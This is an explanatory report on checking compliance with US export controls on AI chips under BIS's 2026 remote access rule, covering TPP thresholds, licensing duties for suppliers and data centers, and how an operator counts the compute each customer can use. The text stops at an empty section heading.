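# Verifying Chip Export Controls Through End-User Obligations and Vendor Telemetry

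## Why renting chips makes export controls hard to check

Export controls are laws that restrict what companies may send abroad, to whom, and for what purpose. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which control goods with both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022, the EAR have restricted China's access to the most powerful AI chips because BIS fears that models trained and run on them could help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and other military or intelligence work.

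Most of these controls developed around physical shipments, which cross borders and require paperwork at each step. But customers can also rent computing power remotely, without a shipment. A company in Shanghai can open an account with a data center in Malaysia, send its code and data over the internet, and download a finished AI model weeks later, without any chip entering China. In November 2026, the United States brought much of this trade under license with BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the "remote access rule". (Following an executive order, the rule uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", to mean "AI".) Cargo inspection methods are of limited help in checking compliance with the rule.

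### The chips and their rating

An AI accelerator is a chip that performs a very large number of simple arithmetic operations at the same time. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first built for drawing images. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists GPUs among the chips that supercomputing and AI depend on. Most of an accelerator's work is the multiply-accumulate operation, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third (D = A × B + C). Training a language model means adjusting its weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until its predictions improve. Both training the model and running it afterwards require an enormous number of multiply-accumulates. One accelerator is far too slow to train a leading model, so buyers connect thousands of them, often eight to a server.

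The EAR rate these chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies. The factor of 2 follows the industry practice of counting a multiply-accumulate as two operations, so twice the MacTOPS figure may be the speed on the datasheet. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains this practice in a note on a related class of chips.

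Nvidia's H100, a widely used data center GPU, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. (National Law Review (2026) gives 15,832, a difference due to rounding.) Using 8-bit operations gives about the same TPP, because the H100 runs them about twice as fast and the formula multiplies speed by bit length. Since November 2023, a TPP of 4,800 has been enough by itself to put a chip in the EAR's top category for AI chips (Mondaq, *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment*, 2023). The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. Chips under these controls, and the servers that contain them, are "covered chips".

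Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' individual TPP ratings. A server with eight H100s has about 126,700, and it takes 758 H100s to pass 12 million, the threshold above which the remote access rule's data center control applies. Because TPP rates speed, an H100 that sat idle all month has the same TPP as one that ran continuously. A licensing officer can calculate the total from a packing list, but it is much less useful for finding out what a particular customer did with the machine.

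### What a license depends on

A license is BIS's permission for a particular transaction or set of transactions. To find out whether it needs one, a company follows BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items*. It looks up the item's classification number, checks that number against the country of ultimate destination, and then considers who will use the item and what for. If the company needs a license and no exception fits, it applies online. For AI chips, the application must give the total aggregate TPP of each item, according to the regulations as reproduced at CustomsMobile.

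BIS also publishes how favorably it will review each class of license application. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and equivalent chips bound for China. To qualify, the exporter must certify several things, including that the recipient has shown sufficient security procedures.

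A destination control depends on the country the chips are sent to. Since November 2026, exporters have needed a license to send covered chips to Malaysia, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States.

An end-user control depends on who gets the item. An exporter needs a license to supply covered chips to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the EAR, which includes China, Russia and Iran). The exporter needs the license even if the chips are going to Frankfurt. Here, "restricted company" means any company covered by this rule.

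An end-use control restricts an item based on what somebody does with it. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) contained one for items intended for a supercomputer in China. The remote access rule contains another, for data centers that give restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP.

Checking the destination country, ownership and use requires quite different evidence. The country is on the shipping label. Ownership takes research, sometimes through several layers of holding companies. Use begins only after delivery, and an operator can change it in an afternoon without anyone outside the building noticing.

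The EAR apply license requirements to three kinds of events: exports, reexports and in-country transfers. *15 C.F.R. § 734.13* defines an export primarily as a shipment or transmission out of the United States. Goods that pass through one country on the way to another count as exports to the final country. A reexport is a shipment or transmission of an item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer occurs within a single foreign country, typically when one company transfers the item to another. American goods remain under the EAR however many times they change hands, as do some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology.

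BIS also counts a change of use as an in-country transfer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) highlights the passage in the remote access rule that applies this to a move "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use". A server can therefore be "transferred" without moving or changing owners, because its operator took on a new customer.

The rules have changed often. BIS introduced the first controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022 and revised the thresholds a year later. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a long period of uncertainty afterward about which parts still applied. The remote access rule formally rescinded most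 of the Diffusion Rule when it took effect on 19 November 2026.

### From the chip maker to the tenant's customer

Half a dozen businesses can be involved between the company that designs an H100 and the person who ultimately benefits from its computing power. An operator runs a data center or cloud service that contains covered chips, and a tenant rents computing power from the operator, directly or through a reseller. The table traces one chip through a long version of this chain.

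| Party | What it does | What it can usually see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Designs the chip and sells it, often to server makers | Serial numbers, direct buyers, some later support requests | Who rents the chip |
| Server maker | Builds the chips into servers | Which chips are in which server, the buyer, the delivery address | What happens after a resale |
| Distributor | Buys servers and sells them on | The next buyer and the stated destination | Whether that buyer keeps them |
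| Data center owner | Provides the building, power and cooling | Racks, electricity use, who comes and goes | What the machines compute, and for whom |
| Cloud operator | Runs the servers and sells access | Accounts, payments, chips assigned, hours of use | A reseller's customers, and often the content of the work |
| Reseller | Buys capacity in bulk and sells it in parts | Its own customers and their bills | The hardware, and often the customer's purpose |
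| Tenant | Runs its code on the rented chips | Its own code, data and clients | The exact machines and their history |
| Tenant's customer | Commissions or uses the resulting model | The finished product | Which chips produced it |

Real chains are often shorter. A large American cloud company may own the building, run the servers and deal with tenants itself, in which case one set of records covers several rows. The chain can also be longer, with two or three resellers between the operator and whoever writes the code.

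Companies near the top of the rental chain know about the hardware, and companies near the bottom know what it is used for. Usually only the cloud operator can see both directly, and even the operator may not see that a customer is working for a restricted company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that BIS intends its controls to cover an operator whose tenant has no Chinese owner but trains models for a Chinese company. The operator's own accounts would show that tenant as an ordinary paying customer.

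The chip seller is even further removed from the renters than the data center is, but under the rule, the seller is expected to obtain the data center's customer checks before shipping. It has no independent way to produce this information, so it has to ask a buyer that wants the sale to go through.

In *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a ChinaTalk discussion from January 2025, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer at Oracle, Google and several other clouds. He also said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data center capacity over a few years. He thought some of it was for companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, whose clients probably included ByteDance, and a lot of it was for ByteDance directly and other Chinese companies. These are an industry analyst's spoken remarks, not backed by documents. But they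 describe at least two ways chips could end up serving ByteDance, either in data centers meant for it directly or through an American cloud company, which would be the recipient named on the delivery note.

### When the chip moves and when it stays

Customs papers are good evidence that a given quantity of goods went from one party to another at a stated address on a given date. That is most of what a control on destinations requires, provided the goods stay where they were delivered. If a server with eight H100s clears customs in Malaysia, the customs entry is the same whether the server then runs fraud checks for a local bank, trains a model for a laboratory in Hangzhou, or leaves for Shenzhen a month later under a false description.

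National trade figures have the same limitation. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips as BIS tightened its controls on China. National Law Review attributes this to data centers built to supply computing power to China, and probably also to chips that were later sent on to China. That is plausible, but import totals cannot show how much of the rise came from each, or how much was ordinary local demand.

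Smuggling, which officials tend to call diversion, means taking a chip to a country or buyer that could not lawfully have received it. Remote access means selling the chip's computing power while the chip stays where it is. An investigator who suspects smuggling can visit the site, count the servers and compare serial numbers with the sales records. But an investigator making the same visit to a data center that rents its whole capacity to a Chinese laboratory would find every chip in place. Even a faultless customer list would not reveal that a third of the servers had been removed. Smuggling and remote access can also occur together, because a smuggler can rent out smuggled chips.

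The law also treated exporting chips and renting them out differently. Sending a controlled chip to China without the required license was a violation. But BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale quotes this advice and calls it widely cited guidance for cloud computing in general. BIS now maintains that a 2023 provision already covered some rentals, which Morrison Foerster considers contestable. Operators who believed the older advice had little reason under export law to record who ultimately owned their tenants or whom those tenants worked for, so records for the years before November 2026 are presumably patchy.

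BIS (2026) presented its remote access rule as bringing protections for remote access into line with those for physical shipments. That describes the policy well enough, but the evidence needed to check compliance is different, because a shipment happens once while a rental continues for as long as the tenant pays.

### What a verifier has to find out

Anyone who checks compliance needs to know where the chips are, who uses them, how much computing power those users get, and what they use it for. Any one of these facts can decide the legal outcome.

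Suppose an operator in Osaka has 2,000 H100s, about 31.7 million aggregate TPP, and rents 700 of them to a company in Singapore. Delivery records and a visit can establish that all 2,000 chips are in Osaka. If the Singapore company is independent and works only for itself and its neighbors, the new data center control does not apply, however many chips it rents. If its ultimate parent is in Beijing, the quantity matters. The 700 chips come to about 11.1 million TPP, which is under the threshold, but 800 would come to 12.7 million and require a license. BIS also reads the rule as covering an independent Singapore company that rents 800 chips to train a model for a Beijing client. But if the Beijing parent uses all 800 only to rank products in an online shop, the operator may not need a license, since the rule exempts "commercial recommender systems" on condition of a report to BIS.

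Nothing crosses a border in any of these variations, and the visit to Osaka would have the same result each time. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips a data center installed lawfully can need a new authorization later if the use of their capacity changes. A verifier therefore has to keep asking about users, quantities and purposes for as long as the chips are running.

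## What the rules require of suppliers, data centers and their customers

The remote access rule added § 744.24 to the EAR. Data centers may still rent chips to restricted companies, but rentals above a set quantity require a license, and BIS says it will decide on applications case by case. Older controls on supplying restricted companies remain in force, as do license requirements for particular countries and separate conditions for chips sold into China. A single data center can fall under several of these rules at once.

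### The data center control

A supplier (anyone who exports, reexports or transfers covered chips) needs a license if it has "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data center, in any country, that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for restricted companies. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that this is the case. According to Morrison Foerster, the control covers advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that chip makers package with AI processors.

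The threshold applies to the access that restricted companies get, not the size of the shipment. Suppose an operator in Frankfurt already rents 800 H100s, about 12.7 million TPP, to a company whose parent is in Beijing, and then orders ten more servers for a German hospital group. The ten servers appear to need a license too, because they are going to a data center over the threshold. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low.

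It is less clear whether an operator has to add up the computing power it provides to all its restricted tenants. WilmerHale describes BIS as counting the access that "companies" within the rule's scope receive, which suggests a combined total. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes more than 12,000,000 TPP going to "a" company from a restricted country, which suggests counting each tenant separately. A data center that rents 200 H100s to each of five unrelated Chinese tenants provides 15.8 million TPP in total but only 3.2 million to any one of them. It needs a license only if the tenants are counted together, so a cautious operator will add them up.

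The rule counts capacity across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Splitting chips between linked facilities therefore does not reduce the capacity counted. If a restricted company rents 400 H100s in Osaka and 400 in Tokyo, each site has 6.3 million TPP, but if a link lets them run as a single pool, the total is 12.7 million. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the capacity for restricted customers separate from the rest.

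The words "to or for" cover tenants that are not restricted companies themselves. In the preamble that Holland & Knight quotes, BIS includes tenants that train models for a restricted company, take part in the training, or provide models to such a company. Providing models is the broadest category. Taken literally, it covers a Korean developer that rents 1,000 H100s to train its own model and then licenses the model to a retailer in Shenzhen, even though nobody in Shenzhen ever used the chips. The quoted wording does not settle whether selling a model's answers through an online service also counts as providing the model. This could be the most important open question in the rule for operators whose tenants sell AI services worldwide.

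The EAR's *de minimis* rule releases many foreign-made products from control if their share of controlled American content is small enough. According to Holland & Knight, companies may not rely on that rule here when they have reason to know of a prohibited use at any point in the chain. In that case, a server assembled abroad around H100s stays under the control. BIS can also notify a company that particular items need a license because it sees an unacceptable risk, regardless of what the company knew.

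### What suppliers must ask, record and pass on

A note to § 744.24(a)(1) requires suppliers to obtain enough information from the foreign data center about its know-your-customer (KYC) checks, and to be able to produce it. According to Holland & Knight, this must include whether persons in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the data center's customers. National Law Review adds that BIS expects suppliers to keep the records.

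These questions go further than the license requirement as BIS describes it, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A fund in Shanghai that holds 15 percent of an otherwise Singaporean tenant is not its ultimate parent, but it is presumably an owner the supplier should know about. Holland & Knight thinks the note may extend "ultimate parent" to cover control as well as ownership. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a broader requirement, under which a supplier needs a license to serve any company located in a restricted country, or owned or controlled from one. BIS's preamble refers only to headquarters and ultimate parents, which favors the narrower reading, but a supplier that learns of Chinese control and ships without a license is still taking a risk.

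The law firms also differ slightly on what happens when a data center refuses to answer or cannot. Holland & Knight and Katten say that the supplier is then presumed to know of a prohibited use. Jones Day and National Law Review call this a warning sign that the supplier has to resolve before it ships. Either way, the shipment stops for the time being. Under the second reading, though, the supplier may be able to save the sale by getting the answer elsewhere, for example from company registers or an outside auditor.

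The presumption puts pressure on data centers that don't respond, but it does much less about a data center that returns a complete-looking customer list that names the wrong owners. The supplier would still have to act on other warning signs, such as an order far larger than the listed customers could plausibly use.

A supplier that ships chips without needing a license must also send the recipient a notice. According to Jones Day, the notice must state that providing more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies will require a license, and that whoever uses or transfers the chips for that purpose must obtain it. National Law Review adds that the supplier must tell the recipient to follow the EAR's KYC guidance. The notice costs almost nothing to send, and its main value may be that an operator with a copy on file will find it hard to claim it did not know that taking on a new tenant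 could require BIS's permission.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and operators may need to look into their customers' customers, but that existing offtake contracts, in which a customer commits to buying a data center's capacity, may not give them the right to do so.

### When the data center itself needs a license

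Once the chips are installed, the operator has to monitor whether the threshold is crossed. A change to a prohibited use counts as an in-country transfer, so BIS requires the data center's owner, its operator or any "other party making the transfer" to get a license. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale. WilmerHale says the rule has no exception for data centers run by American companies.

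That wording can leave it unclear which company is responsible. A finance company may own the servers, a second company may run them, and a reseller may sign up the tenant that takes the total over 12 million TPP. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises companies to settle now who is responsible for licensing and reporting. WilmerHale describes the requirement as falling on those who possess the hardware or are responsible for it, so it may not fall on a tenant that only rents. Most of a tenant's obligations will probably come from its contract, which may require it to disclose its owners and clients and to report changes.

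Data centers that already provided "significant" computing power to restricted companies before the rule's publication have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license if they wish to continue. Because BIS's preamble uses the word "obtain", an application still pending on that date may not be enough.

WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify the prohibition that these licenses would lift. BIS also does not define "significant", though it seems to mean the 12 million threshold. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also finds it unclear which arrangements qualify for the 90 days. Suppose a Chinese tenant had 700 H100s in October 2026 and expanded to 900 in December. Its original 700 chips totaled 11.1 million TPP, which was under the threshold when the rule took effect, so its operator would seem to need a license for the expansion immediately. Shipments already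 in transit have a separate 30-day grace period.

BIS warns that data centers that carry on without a license will "face future export restrictions", which presumably means they would have trouble buying more American chips. This is a serious threat to an operator that plans to grow, but less so to one that already has all the chips it wants. The ordinary penalties for violating the EAR could still apply to such an operator if BIS can show a violation.

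### The exception for recommender systems

An operator can provide more than 12 million TPP to a restricted company without a license if the computing power goes only to "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos a user sees next. BIS considers these less of a threat to national security. To qualify, a system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" (as quoted by Holland & Knight) to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. It must base its suggestions on users' behavior, their past transactions or the attributes of the items.

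The repeated "exclusively" makes the exception narrow. WilmerHale notes that it does not cover any system designed or used to generate new content. An online shop in Hangzhou that rents 900 H100s in Osaka to rank its products would lose the exception if it also used them at night to write product descriptions with a language model, even if ranking took up most of the hours. The invoice for the chips would look the same in either case.

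Using the exception also requires an online report to BIS. WilmerHale says the exporter files it, although the exporter is poorly placed to know how the chips will be used six months later. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) also treats the report as compulsory.

### Supplying chips "for" a restricted company

Rented chips can need a license even below 12 million TPP. The end-user control on restricted companies, in force since 17 November 2023, applies to covered chips supplied "for an entity" that is restricted. BIS originally put this control in § 744.23, but the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the most powerful chips into § 742.6 as part of a new worldwide license requirement.

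When BIS decided not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, said it had not, so supplying a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries still requires a license. BIS added that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require bona fide data center operators to stop using, storing or servicing chips. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) interpreted the requirement the same way and told exporters to keep applying for licenses.

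The guidance was about who receives the chips, but in the preamble to the remote access rule, BIS stated that § 744.23 had always covered chips supplied on a restricted company's behalf as well. For example, the restricted company might buy the chips, directly or indirectly, or it might be the data center's only or "primary" remote user, which BIS takes to mean using more than 50 percent of total compute.

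This test can give the opposite answer to the 12 million threshold:

| Data center | Rented to a Beijing company | Share of total compute | Aggregate TPP | Over 50 percent? | Over 12 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 600 | 60% | 9.5 million | Yes | No |
| 2,000 H100s | 800 | 40% | 12.7 million | No | Yes |
| 1,300 H100s | 600 | 46% | 9.5 million | No | No |

The bottom row could be the same data center as the top row after it installed 300 more chips. The tenant's capacity has not changed, but its share has fallen below half. The passage Holland & Knight quotes does not specify when to measure the share, so it is unclear whether such an expansion would help an operator whose tenant's share was over 50 percent when the chips arrived.

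BIS's claim that § 744.23 has covered renters since 2023 is open to doubt. The version of the section on BIS's website in January 2025 gives a Chinese-headquartered cloud or data server provider located abroad as its example of an entity that chips might be "for". Such a company would most naturally run the hardware itself. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) argues that the 2023 rule did not expressly extend to delivering computing power as a service. Operators could also cite BIS's January 2009 advice on renting out capacity, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes from that advice that the controls did not bar remote access before November 2026.

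BIS nevertheless advises companies that violated § 744.23 to submit a voluntary self-disclosure. This makes the 90-day deadline awkward for some operators, because by applying to continue serving a Chinese tenant that uses most of a data center, they may also reveal several years of what BIS regards as violations.

The 50 percent in this test is a share of computing power. A separate BIS rule extends controls on blacklisted companies to affiliates they own at least 50 percent of, and operators could easily confuse the two. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps the ownership rule suspended through 10 January 2027.

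### Countries where shipments need a license

The remote access rule also requires a license for covered chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their intended use. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) attributes this requirement to BIS's concern that companies were diverting chips from these countries to China and other countries of concern. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. BIS says that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter licensing.

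Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if BIS receives monthly reports with detailed product information. WilmerHale and Morrison Foerster say the supplier must report, while Katten says the American recipient must. The supplier seems more likely, partly because Morrison Foerster names the "exporter, reexporter, or transferor". But a recipient that passes chips on to another American company in the same country would become a transferor, and would then presumably have to report.

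This exemption does not apply to the data center control. The country rule allows an American cloud company's site in Malaysia to receive 2,000 H100s without a license. If the company rents 800 of them to a customer with a parent company in Beijing, § 744.24 applies as it would to any other operator.

Summaries of the rule differ on the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight lists it as a new license destination, with an exception for transactions involving only certain preapproved entities. BIS's summary names only the other five countries, as do WilmerHale and A&O Shearman. The summaries probably differ because the UAE requirement is older. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) includes the UAE among the destinations for which BIS began requiring licenses in October 2023, along with Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Vietnam and many others. The Diffusion Rule replaced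 that list with a worldwide requirement, and Morrison Foerster says that the remote access rule restores the earlier requirements. Covered chips bound for the UAE therefore need a license unless an exception applies. Only Holland & Knight mentions the exception for preapproved entities, so suppliers should confirm who qualifies before relying on it.

### Chips licensed for use in China

For some chips sold into China itself, BIS asks for more information about remote users than § 744.24 requires. In January 2026, BIS introduced case-by-case review for chips such as Nvidia's H200 that have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. One required certification limits the total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau to half the total that US customers have received for domestic use.

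The applicant must also obtain a description of the Chinese recipient's KYC procedures and submit it to BIS. If the recipient will rent the chips out, the applicant must list any intended remote users that are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent there. There is no minimum quantity, so the applicant must list even a customer renting a single server. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney counts 22 countries under the remote access rule, compared with the eight places here, so a company subject to both rules will need to screen its customers against two country lists.

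The applicant must verify that the recipient and its renters will not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the application, unless BIS authorizes it. The recipient and its renters also may not give military or intelligence users, among others, remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. A trained model can be copied in minutes, so these promises are among the hardest in the rule to check.

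Before export, an independent American laboratory must confirm that the chips match the application. It may test a sample from each batch and must have no financial stake in the companies involved. Its tests are good evidence of what left the United States, but they cannot show who uses the chips in China. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant elements of the other certifications using "any methods it deems appropriate", but it does not name any specific methods.

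Together, the review policies make renting chips look easier to license than owning them. A supplier's application to export H200s to a company in Beijing can get case-by-case review. The January rule kept a presumption of denial for exports to that company's subsidiaries outside the restricted countries. But if a subsidiary instead rents more than 12 million TPP from a local operator, the remote access rule provides for case-by-case review.

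### The system that BIS withdrew

In October 2024, BIS opened its "validated end-user" program to data centers, so that operators it had vetted in advance could receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that applicants might have to give BIS detailed information about their customers and security measures, and that the host government would have to give assurances that the technology would be safe.

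The Diffusion Rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, built on this program and also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), one exception to the worldwide license requirement covered 18 U.S. allies and partners. Another covered small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per recipient each year, or about 1,700 H100s.

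The rule also divided validated end users into two classes, universal and national. Universal validated end users came from the United States and certain allied and partner countries, and could build data centers around the world under a single authorization. Each had to keep at least 75 percent of its controlled chips in those countries. It also had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries under its authorization, according to the regulations as reproduced at CustomsMobile. National validated end users could build data centers in specified places up to a specified size.

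Under these conditions, operators would have regularly told BIS how many chips they had and where. But the remote access rule abolished the validated end-user authorization for data centers, along with most of the Diffusion Rule. The present system relies more on suppliers' questions and on operators applying for a license when their tenants change. WilmerHale observes that the Diffusion Rule's small-order allowance was more than twice the new 12 million threshold. This is only a rough guide to strictness, because the allowance limited what a recipient could buy in a year, while the threshold limits what restricted companies can use.

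### Duties and the records that would show a breach

The remote access rule is binding while BIS takes comments on it. Morrison Foerster says the comment period ends on 19 January 2027. BIS does not appear to have amended or clarified the rule by early December 2026. According to BIS's press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so the officials who have to answer companies' questions about it may not have chosen its wording.

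The table lists the main duties. For most of them, the company that would be in breach holds at least some of the evidence.

| Duty | Who bears it | Fact that would show a breach | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a license before supplying a data center that is over the threshold | Supplier | It shipped without one, knowing that restricted companies had or would get more than 12 million TPP there | Supplier for orders and correspondence; operator for tenants and capacity |
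| Obtain and keep information on the data center's KYC checks | Supplier | It shipped with no such information on file, or with obvious gaps | Supplier; operator for the checks themselves |
| Resolve a data center's failure to answer | Supplier | It shipped while its questions were still open | Supplier |
| Notify the recipient about later changes of use | Supplier shipping without a license | It cannot produce a notice for the shipment | Supplier and recipient |
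| Get a license before a change to a restricted use | Owner, operator or other party making the transfer | Restricted companies' access passed 12 million TPP without a license | Operator; resellers for their own customers |
| Get a license for existing services by 17 February 2027 | Data centers that were over the threshold before publication | The service continued after that date without a license | Operator for the service; BIS for licenses |
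| Keep within the recommender exception and report its use | Exporter for the report; operator and tenant for the use | The chips did other work, or nobody filed a report | Tenant for its software; operator for some usage data; BIS for reports |
| Get a license for chips supplied "for" a restricted company | Supplier | The company bought the chips, or used more than 50 percent of total compute, without a license | Seller and buyer for the purchase; operator for shares of use |
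| Get a license for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Supplier | Chips went without a license to a recipient with no American headquarters or parent | Supplier; customs authorities for cross-border shipments |
| Report monthly on exempt shipments to those five countries | Supplier, on most readings | A shipment is missing from the reports | BIS for reports; supplier and recipient for deliveries |
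| Disclose remote users of H200-class chips in China | License applicant, relying on the recipient | A user from one of the eight listed places had access but was not on the list | Recipient in China; BIS for the list |
| Keep trained model weights from undisclosed users | Recipient and its renters, with the applicant verifying | An undisclosed user has the weights without BIS's authorization | Whoever sent or received the weights |
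| Have H200-class chips tested before export to China | Exporter, through an independent laboratory | Chips left without a certificate, or performed above the stated limits | Laboratory, exporter and BIS |

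## Counting the compute a customer can use

To find out whether it is over the 12 million threshold, an operator has to calculate one aggregate TPP figure from its lists of machines and customer accounts, a process called compute accounting. Good compute accounting shows how much aggregate TPP each restricted company could use at any given time, and produces enough records for someone else to repeat the calculation. BIS does not appear to have published a standard method, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says companies will have to devise a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across their entire customer base.

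### From serial numbers to aggregate TPP

The count starts with an inventory of covered chips. For each chip, the operator records the exact model, the serial number, the server and site, and the dates it entered and left service. Chips fail and technicians replace them, so if the operator records only "95 servers" without serial numbers, an auditor cannot match the inventory to the seller's records or tell whether a chip sent for repair came back.

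Operators also have to avoid counting the same hardware twice. According to WilmerHale, aggregate TPP includes listed equipment as well as chips, and a server full of GPUs is itself listed equipment. An operator could mistakenly count both the rating of an eight-GPU server and the ratings of the GPUs inside it.

BIS will have a partial inventory of its own for some sites. According to National Law Review, the monthly reports on exempt shipments to Malaysia and the other four countries give the product name and stock code, TPP, quantity, date, the parties and their ultimate parents. BIS could use these reports to estimate how much computing power a site should contain. That list does not include serial numbers, so the reports may not help BIS trace individual chips.

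The operator then needs a TPP rating for each chip model. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that the remote access rule did not change the technical parameters for controlled chips, so an operator can usually start from the ratings its suppliers already use. At the H100's rating of 15,832, a customer crosses the threshold with the 758th chip.

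It takes far fewer of the newer chips to exceed the threshold. Nvidia's specification for its eight-GPU B200 server gives 36 petaflops (36,000 trillion operations a second) at 8 bits, or 4.5 petaflops per chip. Each B200's TPP is therefore 4,500 × 8 = 36,000, so 334 of them exceed the threshold. National Law Review, which calls its figures ballpark estimates, also arrives at 334. It puts the later B300 at 54,000 TPP, so 223 of those would exceed the threshold.

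Nvidia often advertises speeds "with sparsity", which a chip reaches only if it can skip over zeros in the data. The H100's 16-bit speed with sparsity is about 1,979 trillion operations a second, twice the ordinary figure, but TPP uses the ordinary one. An operator that copied the sparse figure from the datasheet would think 379 H100s were enough to cross the threshold. AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a Chinese law firm's guide to the rule, warns against using advertised peaks, sparse figures or rough numbers from online articles in place of the technical documents.

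The type of server can matter too. Nvidia rates its eight-GPU B300 server at 108 petaflops at 4 bits without sparsity, or 54,000 TPP per chip. It rates the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips from the same generation, at 1,080 petaflops, or 60,000 TPP per chip. National Law Review applies the lower per-chip rating to both products and concludes that three racks total about 11.7 million TPP, just under the threshold. Using Nvidia's rack rating, the total is almost 13 million.

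Next, the operator works out which chips each tenant could use, and when. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) advises companies to review computing allocations along with customer ownership. Most of the evidence is in two sets of records that operators already keep for other reasons:

- **Billing records** typically give the account, the product, the region, the start and end times, the quantity and the price. They may leave out free credits or use by an affiliate, and a year's reservation may appear as a flat monthly fee.
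- **Scheduler records** come from the software that assigns work to machines. Slurm, a widely used open-source scheduler, can log the user, the account, the start and end times and the number of GPUs for each job.

Neither usually mentions TPP, so the operator has to match each product name to the inventory. With "bare-metal" rentals, where a tenant gets whole servers and runs its own software on them, the operator may have no scheduler records at all. These rentals are still easy to count, because the tenant has every chip in its servers for the whole rental. (Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026) suggests that renting them to restricted companies may be hard to square with BIS's reading of the older control on chips supplied "for" such companies.)

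After grouping the accounts by company, the operator can calculate:

A(c, t) = Σ n(c, m, t) × TPP(m)

Here n(c, m, t) is the number of chips of model m that company c can use at time t, and the sum covers every model. If a restricted company can use 300 H100s and 200 B200s at a given time, its total is 300 × 15,832 + 200 × 36,000, or about 11.9 million TPP. Three more H100s would bring the total to just under 12 million, and a fourth would put it over.

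To get a combined figure for several restricted companies, the operator should add their totals at each point in time and take the highest sum. Adding each company's monthly maximum instead can overstate the total. If one company has 600 H100s by day and another has the same 600 by night, their separate maximums add up to 19 million TPP, but together they never have more than 9.5 million.

Finally, the operator has to keep the evidence. The EAR generally require companies to retain records for five years after an export or the end of the transaction. For a rental, it would be sensible to count from the day the service ends. Detailed scheduler logs take up a lot of space, and operators may delete them much sooner unless someone decides to keep them. AnJie Broad recommends keeping the calculations and the sources of the technical figures so that others can check each judgment. An operator should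 also save the network settings used at the time, which help show whether two sites were linked.

### Two tenants at linked sites

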